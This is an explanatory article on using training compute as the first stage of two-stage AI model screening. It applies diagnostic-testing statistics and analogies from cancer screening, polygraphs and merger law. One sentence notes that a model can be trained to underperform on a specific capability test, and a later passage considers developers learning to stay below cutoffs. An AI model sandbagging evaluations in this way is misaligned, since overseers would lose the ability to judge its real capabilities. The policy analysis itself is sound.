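# Training compute as a first test: how two-stage screening of AI models works and what it misses

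## What does it mean to use training compute as a first test?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The European Union set a cutoff at 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order, revoked in January 2025, set one at 10^26. Counting operations is much easier than finding out whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, which takes specialists, money and access to the finished model. Many proposals therefore count operations for every model and reserve the harder test for models above the cutoff. Medicine has long used a cheap test to screen a whole population and a thorough examination for the people who test positive, and its reasoning about errors applies to AI models with little change.

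### Counting the operations

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the model data (for a language model, text cut into short pieces called tokens) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all the arithmetic in this process uses floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. One calculation with these numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

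FLOP measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the first to the distance a car has travelled and the second to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

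For many language models a developer can skip the chips and estimate the total from the model's design. The European Commission (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb in its guidelines for companies that the EU's AI Act covers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European cutoff. Doubling the training tokens would bring it to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over the cutoff.

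The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Where the rule fits badly, a developer can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the chip's peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

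People disagree about which compute to count. The AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on bulk data, because research linking compute to performance concerns that run and because fine-tuning typically adds only about 1%. The second reason has quickly become weaker. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute after pre-training.

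These differences probably matter less for a first filter than they seem to. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, so a 30% error equals about two months of growth. An error of that size matters much only for models close to the cutoff.

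### A filter, then an examination

The first step in the two-step design is to compare a model's training compute with the cutoff and flag every model above it. Flagged models then go to a second-stage evaluation, in which testers try to find out what the model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with a pathogen or can break into a well-defended network. Only the result of that evaluation determines what else the developer must do. If the testers find nothing worrying, the developer has no obligations beyond paying for the tests.

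Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls this approach a "two-stage regulatory system". The essay was written in October 2024, the month after California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute cutoff. It proposed a cutoff between GPT-4's training compute and the amount then expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the cutoff, and if none proved dangerous, regulators would raise it for the next generation.

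A lawmaker can also make the compute cutoff the only test. For example, a statute could require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to guard it against theft, restrict who may use it and submit to yearly audits, whatever any evaluation shows. The two designs may treat a large, dangerous model in much the same way. But if a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer faces only one evaluation under the two-step design but has ongoing duties under the single cutoff.

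Heim and Koessler think compute is fit only for the lighter role. They argue that a crude measure should trigger requirements that are light and easy to reverse, while burdensome and final ones should wait for a better measure. They allow some precautions from the start, such as strong cybersecurity during training, as long as the developer may drop them if the evaluation shows they were unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want a cutoff to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". These views are not fully independent, since Heim is an author of both papers and of the Joint Research Centre study.

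*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds as an initial filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures. Capability thresholds name things a model must not be able to do without extra protection. Risk thresholds state how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In the British nuclear industry, for instance, a plant that exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year is unacceptable. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and risk matters most. Koessler and her co-authors regard risk thresholds as the ideal basis for decisions, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that yet and recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

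The main argument for having a filter is cost. Transformer argues that without one, developers would have to run expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger, and that the burden would fall hardest on small companies. The essay concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter would miss, but it considers this too expensive. It does not estimate how many dangerous models the filter would miss.

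Regulators outside AI already work in two steps. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and proceed to a fuller assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. These precedents support the two-step design better than they support the choice of compute, because the number of operations used to train a model is much more loosely connected to harm than the concentration of a harmful substance or the number of people a platform reaches.

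### From compute to risk

Despite that looser connection, Heim and Koessler have several reasons for preferring compute to other candidates for the first test. Timing may be the most important. Developers can calculate compute from the training plan, whereas benchmark scores require a trained model and user counts require a released one. Companies also have good reason to calculate it accurately, because training is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the final training run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before pre-training begins that a model will exceed the cutoff. A regulator could therefore learn about a model before its training starts, though nobody could evaluate it yet.

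Large training runs are expensive, so small firms and university groups stay below the cutoff, at least until computing gets cheaper. A compute cutoff is also harder to evade than a capability test. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but training with less compute and the same methods makes the model worse.

Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. A company that rents out data centres can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model design. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both the hardware estimate and the 6 × P × D estimate, so that any mismatch is visible. They are less hopeful about finding undeclared training runs, and they expect comprehensive checking to remain limited without new legal powers or international agreements.

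Training compute is useful as a first test only if it is related to risk. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

Loss is the model's average error on its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next token. In experiments over many model sizes, researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and they call these regularities scaling laws. The link between compute and loss is the firmest one, but it is an observed pattern, and a new way of building models could break it.

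The link between loss and capability is less reliable. Lower loss generally brings better performance, but larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others ability has seemed to jump after little progress for a long time. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well but performance on any single task poorly. This is a problem for safety screening, which is meant to detect a few specific abilities.

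Capability is only part of risk. The harm from a model that can find software flaws also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how quickly defenders fix the flaws, perhaps using the same model.

Compute becomes a weaker guide to risk with each imperfect link between them. Suppose each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk by no other route. In the simplest linear case, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The numbers are invented, but they show how three fairly strong correlations can combine into a much weaker one. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and some critics doubt that it is good enough even for a filter.

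### Describing the errors of a screen

Judging how good a screen is requires first naming its target condition, the property it is meant to find. In medicine that might be bowel cancer. For the compute screen it is a capability that could cause large-scale harm, and "dangerous model" is short for a model that has it. Because the target is a capability, nobody has to predict what people will do with the model. But this target leaves out harms that depend mostly on how people use a model, such as biased hiring software or sexual images made without consent, and a compute cutoff is a poor tool against them.

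Every model is then either dangerous or harmless, and either above or below the cutoff. Here is an invented population of 1,000 models:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the cutoff (flagged) | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Below the cutoff | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Lowering the cutoff can raise sensitivity but never reduce it, and it usually reduces specificity because the screen flags more harmless models.

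Prevalence is the share of dangerous models in the population, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The screen correctly clears 95% of harmless models, but harmless models are so much more common that they still make up about three-quarters of those flagged. Positive predictive value falls as prevalence falls. If only 2 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 3%.

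A figure of 25%, or even 3%, would be hard to defend if crossing the cutoff alone brought heavy duties. But it may be acceptable as the first of two steps, because testers then have 65 models to examine instead of 1,000.

All of these percentages depend on where someone draws the line between the two columns. Suppose a stricter regulator also counts less severe capabilities as dangerous, so that 60 of the 1,000 models now qualify, 30 of them above the cutoff. Sensitivity then drops from 80% to 50% and positive predictive value rises from 25% to 46%, even though the models and the cutoff are the same. Anyone who claims that a compute cutoff catches or misses most dangerous models therefore has to specify which models count as dangerous.

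A definition of dangerous capabilities has to do more than list topics. For help with biological weapons, for example, it has to specify who receives the help, how much further they get than they would with a search engine, and whether the model has extra tools or fine-tuning. Tools and fine-tuning can matter a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The AI Act instead defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition because its competitors have improved, even if what it could help someone do hasn't changed.

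## How do the errors of two tests in a row combine?

Under the two-step design, a model counts as positive only if its training compute exceeds the cutoff and testers then find a dangerous capability in it. This serial rule produces fewer false alarms than acting on the compute screen alone, but it usually misses more dangerous models.

### The serial rule

Write Se1 and Sp1 for the sensitivity and specificity of the compute screen, and Se2 and Sp2 for those of the evaluation. For the procedure to find a dangerous model, the compute screen has to flag it, which happens with probability Se1, and the evaluation then has to come out positive. Multiplying the two probabilities gives:

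Overall sensitivity = Se1 × P(evaluation positive | flagged, dangerous)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A among the cases where B holds. No probability exceeds 1, so the overall sensitivity cannot exceed Se1, and this limit is the detection ceiling. If the compute screen flags 80% of dangerous models, the whole procedure finds at most 80% of them. Better testers and more testing time can bring the last factor closer to 1, but they don't change Se1. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where patients whom the first test wrongly clears never get the second test, however sensitive it is.

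A harmless model ends up as a false alarm only if both tests are wrong about it. The compute screen flags it with probability 1 − Sp1, and the evaluation must then come out positive as well:

Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × P(evaluation positive | flagged, harmless)

By the same reasoning, the overall specificity is never lower than Sp1.

Both formulas depend on how the evaluation performs on flagged models in particular, which testers may not know. The calculation is simpler if the two tests err independently. That means a dangerous model above the cutoff is exactly as likely to test positive in the evaluation as a dangerous model below it, and the same holds for harmless models. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, give the formulas for that case:

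Overall sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)

In a COVID-19 example, a rapid test with an assumed sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 97% is followed by a laboratory test with a sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%. Together the tests have a sensitivity of 63%, lower than either alone, and a specificity of 99.94%.

### One thousand models

Take again the invented population of 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, and a compute screen with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose the evaluation has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which are also invented figures, and errs independently of the screen.

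Testers examine all 65 flagged models, 16 dangerous and 49 harmless. On average they correctly identify 14.4 of the dangerous ones (90% of 16) and wrongly label 4.9 of the harmless ones as dangerous (10% of 49). The positive predictive value rises from 25% to 75%, because 14.4 of the 19.3 models that now count as positive are dangerous. Overall sensitivity is 14.4 out of 20, or 72%. Of the 5.6 dangerous models missed, 4 were below the cutoff and 1.6 passed the evaluation. Even with a perfect evaluation, testers would find only 16 of the 20.

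A regulator could also act on the compute screen alone, or skip it and have testers evaluate every model:

| | Compute screen only | Evaluate flagged models | Evaluate all models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluations | 0 | 65 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous models found | 16 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 5.6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 49 | 4.9 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 75% | 16% |

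Evaluating every model takes about 15 times as much work as evaluating only the flagged ones. It finds 3.6 more dangerous models but also produces 93 more false alarms. Each additional dangerous model takes about 260 extra evaluations to find, compared with 4.5 evaluations for each one found above the cutoff. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the harm that a missed model could do.

The same evaluation has a positive predictive value of 75% among flagged models but only 16% among all models, because dangerous models make up 25% of the flagged group and 2% of the whole population. A compute screen therefore saves work and also makes a positive result more likely to be right.

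Before any test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A positive result multiplies the odds by the test's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate. For the compute screen, that is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which makes the odds 16 to 49. For the evaluation, it is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, which makes them 144 to 49, a positive predictive value of about 75%. If only 2 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the starting odds would be 1 to 499, and the same two positive results would bring them to 144 to 499, a positive predictive value of about 22%.

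The order of the tests affects how many evaluations are needed but not the outcome. Pokharel and colleagues point out that when both tests have to be positive, their combined sensitivity and specificity are the same whichever comes first. Testers who evaluated all 1,000 models and then compared the training compute of the positive ones with the cutoff would end up with the same 14.4 dangerous and 4.9 harmless models, but would have run 935 more evaluations.

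### Tests that make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, uses formulas that allow for shared errors:

Overall sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + c

Overall specificity = 1 − ((1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + d)

The term c is positive if the two tests tend to detect the same dangerous cases, and d is positive if they tend to raise false alarms about the same harmless ones. Both are zero if the tests err independently. The ceiling holds for any possible value of c, because a dangerous model that the compute screen misses is never evaluated.

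In the invented example, c can have little effect on the overall sensitivity. If the evaluation would detect 90% of all dangerous models, the overall sensitivity is between 70% and 80%, so the procedure finds between 14 and 16 of them. The number of false alarms could be anywhere from 0 to 49. At the upper end, every harmless model that the compute screen flags also tests positive in the evaluation, so the evaluation removes no false alarms.

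Even a modest correlation between the two tests' results greatly increases false alarms. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 among dangerous models and also among harmless ones. The procedure then finds 15.1 dangerous models, slightly more than before, but false alarms rise from 4.9 to about 24, and the positive predictive value falls from 75% to 39%.

Fanshawe and colleagues examined the records of 1,309 patients in Oxford who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the errors were independent, about 11 would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results would therefore remove only about half of the first test's false alarms, compared with more than 90% if the errors were independent.

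Repeating the same test is an extreme case, since whatever caused the first false alarm may still be present. A compute screen and a capability evaluation have much less in common, but they probably share some causes of false alarms. For instance, if testers rely on biology exam questions, a large model may score well because it knows a lot, even if it couldn't help anyone make a weapon. Large harmless models would then tend to test positive twice. An evaluation that measures something other than general knowledge would remove more of the false alarms.

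### Stool tests before colonoscopy

Screening for bowel cancer is a good example of a serial rule because researchers have measured what the first test misses. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) checks a stool sample for traces of blood. It is cheap, and people can take the sample at home. If the amount of blood exceeds a cutoff, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. This procedure, colonoscopy, is unpleasant and expensive but much more accurate.

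Imperiale, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Multitarget Stool DNA Test for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, studied 20,176 adults without symptoms who all had a colonoscopy, whatever their stool test showed. Colonoscopy found cancer in 98 people. FIT was positive for 66 of them (67.3%) and negative for the other 32. A programme that offered colonoscopy only after a positive FIT could have found at most 66 of the 98 cancers in that round of screening, however accurate the colonoscopies were.

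Using FIT first would also have reduced the number of people who needed a colonoscopy from more than 20,000 to roughly 1,500. These included about 930 false alarms among people with neither cancer nor an advanced precancerous growth, for a specificity of 94.8%, and about 500 of the 2,144 people with advanced growths (23.3%). Only about 4% of the 1,500 had cancer. If the target condition includes advanced growths, which doctors also want to find and remove, the positive predictive value rises to about 38%, but sensitivity falls to about 25%.

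Exact Sciences paid for the study, which was mainly a trial of the company's own rival to FIT, a stool test that looks for altered DNA as well as blood. The DNA test was positive in 92 of the 98 cancers, which raises the ceiling from 67% to 94%. But its specificity was 90.6%, so about 2,700 people would have been sent for colonoscopy. Compared with FIT, that is about 1,200 more colonoscopies for 26 more cancers caught. ACP's *A next-generation mt-sDNA test had 94% sensitivity for colorectal cancer* (2024) reports a commentary that questioned whether the DNA test is better or simply refers more people, and recommended comparing the tests at the same referral rate. A lower FIT cutoff would also have caught more cancers. Similarly, any measure proposed in place of compute may look more sensitive only because it flags more models.

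Measuring the sensitivity of FIT took more than 20,000 colonoscopies, which found only 98 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from 57% to 76%. Most programmes perform colonoscopies only on people with a positive stool test and have to estimate how many cancers they miss, which can introduce verification bias. For the first round of the Dutch national programme, *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* gives a sensitivity of 84.4% by one method and 76.4% by another.

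Two English studies of patients with symptoms show the effect of prevalence on real figures. *Diagnostic performance of a faecal immunochemical test for patients with low-risk symptoms* followed 3,890 people in South West England, of whom 51, or 1.3%, turned out to have bowel cancer. *The Fast Track FIT study* covered 5,040 people in Yorkshire and Humber whose doctors already suspected cancer, and 151 of them, or 3.0%, had it. The studies used different cutoffs, but the accuracy was almost the same:

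| | South West England | Yorkshire and Humber |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.0% | 15.1% |

A positive test was about twice as likely to mean cancer in Yorkshire, where the disease was about twice as common.

In South West England, 99.8% of the people with a negative test had no cancer. This figure is high mostly because the disease was rare, as 98.7% of all the patients had no cancer. The test still missed 8 of the 51 cancers. Likewise, 99.6% of the models below the cutoff in the invented example are harmless, although the screen misses a fifth of the dangerous ones.

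The formulas apply only if everyone with a positive first test gets the second one. In the South West study, however, only 458 of the 618 people with a positive test had an urgent referral to a specialist within three months. If testers evaluated only three-quarters of flagged models, chosen at random, the number of dangerous models found in the invented example would fall from 14.4 to 10.8.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

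A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. US security agencies use it to screen their staff. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence and worked through a hypothetical case. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. The examiners can set the threshold for failing low, to catch most spies, or high, to spare loyal staff:

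| | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| High threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the low threshold, an employee who fails has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy. With the high threshold, that chance is still only about 5%, and most of the spies pass.

The Council found that the base rate, its term for prevalence, matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. It compares two uses of one polygraph test, somewhat less accurate than the one in the table. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, a suspect who fails the test has an 81% chance of being guilty. If 1 in 1,000 employees is guilty, an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance. A regulator who has seen an evaluation work well on a few models already under suspicion should therefore expect a much larger share of its alarms to be false if testers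 apply it to every new model.

A serial rule can help when prevalence is low, but only if the second test is good. The Council notes that medicine usually has a more accurate follow-up for a positive screening result, such as colonoscopy after a stool test. It found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Failing the polygraph at the low threshold multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5, from 1:999 to 5:999. A follow-up as good as the invented AI evaluation would multiply them by another 9 and bring the probability to about 4%. To reach even odds, a follow-up would have to multiply them by 200, for example by detecting every spy and wrongly implicating only 1 loyal employee in 200.

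The Council concluded that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, should treat failed tests "only as triggers for detailed follow-up investigation" and should not base decisions about staff on them. Heim and Koessler recommend much the same role for a compute cutoff. Acting on the first result alone can do harm. The Council cites an earlier commission's finding that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in effect suspended, some for years.

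After the review, the US Department of Energy cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the total number of false alarms, but a loyal employee who is still tested is as likely to fail as before. A person who fails is more likely than before to be a spy only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

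The Council also worried about employees who pass. After meeting officials in several agencies, it had the impression that many regarded a passed polygraph as clearing the employee of suspicion. A pass at the high threshold lowers the chance that a given employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245. If managers relax other precautions because of a pass, the agency may be less safe than it was without the test.

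### When a serial design is the right one

The case for testing in series is strongest when the second test is too expensive to give to everyone. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 people, using a rapid test first reduces the number of laboratory tests to 16,400 if 20% of people are infected and to 3,034 if 0.05% are. The saving is therefore largest when the condition is rare.

Two tests in series also miss fewer cases when the condition is rare. The two COVID tests together miss 37% of infections at any prevalence. In a population of 100,000, that is 7,400 missed infections at 20% prevalence and about 18 at 0.05%. At 20% prevalence, giving everyone the laboratory test alone would miss 2,000. Pokharel and colleagues therefore warn that testing in series can miss many cases where infection is common. Rarity is less reassuring for AI models, because one missed model could do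 far more harm than one missed infection.

The first test in a series should be highly sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms, because later tests can't catch the cases it misses. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and using a highly specific one only for people who test positive, as HIV programmes do. The specific test can then be expensive or slow, because few people need it.

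Suppose that a lower compute cutoff raised the screen's sensitivity in the invented example from 80% to 95% and reduced its specificity from 95% to 85%. The screen would flag 166 models instead of 65. After the evaluation, the procedure would have found 17.1 dangerous models instead of 14.4, with 14.7 false alarms instead of 4.9. Each additional dangerous model found would take about 37 more evaluations, compared with about 260 if testers moved from the original cutoff to evaluating every model.

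Data from Canada suggest that a stricter first test may gain little. Shahidi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Correlating Quantitative Fecal Immunochemical Test Results with Neoplastic Findings on Colonoscopy*, analysed 20,322 people in British Columbia who had a colonoscopy after a positive FIT. Doubling the FIT cutoff would have raised the positive predictive value for cancer by only 1.5% and missed 13.6% of the cancers the programme found.

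A serial design makes little sense if the second test is cheap enough to run on every model, or if it mostly repeats the first test's mistakes. It is also a poor choice if the first test has low sensitivity and a miss would do serious harm. In that case, it may be better to add another first test and examine every model that either one flags.

Sensitivity can also fall over time if the people being tested learn how the test works. The National Research Council raises this problem for the polygraph, because serious spies have the most reason to practise beating it and get the most help. If developers of dangerous models learned to stay below the compute cutoff and the screen's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, even a perfect second-stage evaluation would find only 8 of the 20 dangerous models.

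## Why does a model missed by the first test stay missed?

In the invented example, 4 of the 20 dangerous models used too little training compute to reach the cutoff. They stay missed because testers evaluate only flagged models, the results of those evaluations don't show that any dangerous models were missed, and repeating the compute screen produces the same result.

Under the serial rule, an evaluation can clear a flagged model, but the 935 models below the cutoff are never evaluated. Four of them are dangerous, but the regulator can't see this, so it doesn't know to lower the cutoff.

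### Verification bias

Suppose the evaluation is perfect, so testers identify all 16 dangerous models above the cutoff. A regulator who wants to know how well the compute screen works might count how many of the known dangerous models it flagged. The result is 16 out of 16, or 100%. If the screen had flagged only 2 of the 20 dangerous models, the result would be 2 out of 2, which is also 100%.

Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when the result of the first test decides which cases get the second, and researchers then judge the first test using only the cases that got both. It is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major journals had this bias.

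Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for verification bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through it with an invented group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, and only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

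The correction assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of those with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of those with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The scan therefore picked up about 67 of 117 cancers, and its sensitivity is only 57%. In general:

Corrected sensitivity = (N1 × p1) / (N1 × p1 + N0 × p0)

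For AI models, N1 is the number of models above the cutoff, and p1 is the share of those evaluated that turn out to be dangerous. N0 and p0 are the same quantities below the cutoff. In the invented population, N1 × p1 is 16 and N0 is 935. But if testers evaluate no models below the cutoff, they have no value for p0 and can't calculate the sensitivity. Guessing p0 is risky because N0 is so large that a small change in p0 greatly changes the result. A p0 of zero gives a sensitivity of 100%, a p0 of 1% gives 63%, and a p0 of 5% gives 25%.

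Evaluating a few models below the cutoff would not reliably show how many the first test misses either. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity rises from 57% to 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans find one cancer instead of five, and to 100% if they find none. They also describe a real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination. The researchers found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

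The correction also fails if something other than the first test affects which models get the second. When evaluators test a model below the cutoff, they will often have picked it because it seemed unusually capable, so the share of dangerous models in that group is a poor estimate of the share among the rest of the 935.

Verification bias does not distort all of the regulator's figures. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values are unbiased when only the first test's result decides who gets the second. The regulator can therefore work out that 16 of 65 flagged models, or 25%, are dangerous. Treating all 935 models below the cutoff as harmless also gives a specificity of 95.0%, almost exactly the true figure, because only four of them are dangerous. The regulator would have good figures for false alarms but none for misses. Developers of the 49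 harmless flagged models could point to the burden on them when asking for a higher cutoff, but nobody asking for a lower one could point to the four missed models.

### Random and systematic misses

Many medical screening programmes test people again every year or every few years. If a test detects 70% of cases and each round is independent of the last, two rounds miss only 30% × 30%, or 9%, of cases and find the other 91%. This calculation assumes that every miss is due to chance, as when a bowel tumour happens not to bleed on the day a patient takes the sample. Other misses are systematic, meaning that their cause is still there at the next test, as with tumours that rarely bleed.

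How much repetition helps depends on the mixture. In each row below, the test finds 70% of cases in the first round:

| Chance of detection in each round | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% for every case | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 90% for half the cases, 50% for the rest | 70% | 87% | 94% |
| 100% for 70% of cases, 0% for the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The compute screen belongs in the bottom row. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP is below a cutoff of 10^25 no matter how often someone checks. A new estimate could move a model across the cutoff only if the model is already very close to it. Further training can add enough compute to bring a model over the cutoff. Otherwise the regulator has to lower the cutoff, which amounts to using a different test.

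Time also helps doctors in a way that it doesn't help regulators, because a tumour that was too small to notice usually grows and is easier to find at the next round. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* cites a review of old X-ray images from Norway's breast screening programme. Of 1,225 cancers found at a later round, the reviewers judged that the programme had missed 266, or 22%, at the round before. An AI model can also become more dangerous after its first check, for instance if someone connects it to better tools. But new tools don't add to its training compute, so a second compute screen would not detect the change.

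### Cancers that appear between rounds

Breast cancer screening programmes can discover misses without relying on their own tests. Some women find a lump or develop other symptoms a year or two after a normal result, and their doctors diagnose cancer before the next screening appointment. A programme can estimate its sensitivity by counting these cases, which are called interval cancers.

England invites women between 50 and 71 to breast screening every three years. According to *Breast screening*, the programme's guidance on interval cancers (updated in 2024), screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women screened, and about 3 more have an interval cancer. If all the interval cancers count as misses, the sensitivity is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

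Not all of these cancers were visible at screening, however. The programme keeps the old images, and at least two reviewers examine them independently before seeing the images from the later diagnosis. In about 80% of cases, the old image shows no visible cancer. In 13% it shows changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% it shows a cancer that most readers would have detected. If only the last two groups count as misses, sensitivity is about 94%. So the programme can look mediocre or very good, depending on whether cancers that nobody could have seen at the time count as misses.

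Even counting interval cancers can be difficult, because they are diagnosed outside the screening programme. The association that coordinates Germany's programme has no national figures for them. Strict data protection rules and a patchwork of regional cancer registries make it hard to link the records, and researchers had linked them for only two of the 16 states. Heinze, Czwikla and colleagues (2023), in *German mammography screening program*, instead used claims data from a health insurer with almost 9 million members. They followed up nearly 2 million screening examinations for about two years each and counted 10,916 cancers found by screening and 4,158 interval cancers. They estimated that the programme found 70% to 72% of cancers, depending on the year.

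The method works because untreated breast cancer usually becomes noticeable, doctors diagnose it regardless of the last screening result, and someone records every diagnosis. A regulator using a compute screen can't count on any of these.

### Mergers too small to report

US competition law also uses a size cutoff. Since 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies planning a merger above a certain value to notify the authorities and wait, so that officials can investigate before the deal closes. An amendment that took effect in February 2001 raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million. The authorities could still challenge mergers below the new threshold, but companies no longer had to report them.

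Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to find out what happens when a regulator stops looking. He took mergers from a commercial database that lists deals whether or not anyone has notified the authorities. He then compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. Within each group he also compared mergers between firms in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with all other mergers. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) gives these yearly averages:

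| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Newly exempt** | | |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| **Still reportable** | | |
| Mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 286 | 250 |

Although the authorities kept their legal power over small mergers, investigations of newly exempt mergers fell from about 7.5 per 100 mergers to fewer than 1. The rate for larger mergers hardly changed, at 19 or 20 per 100. The figure of 12 is partly an estimate, because Wollmann had data on investigations outside the notification system from only one of the two federal authorities and doubled that authority's numbers. But the drop is too large for the doubling to explain.

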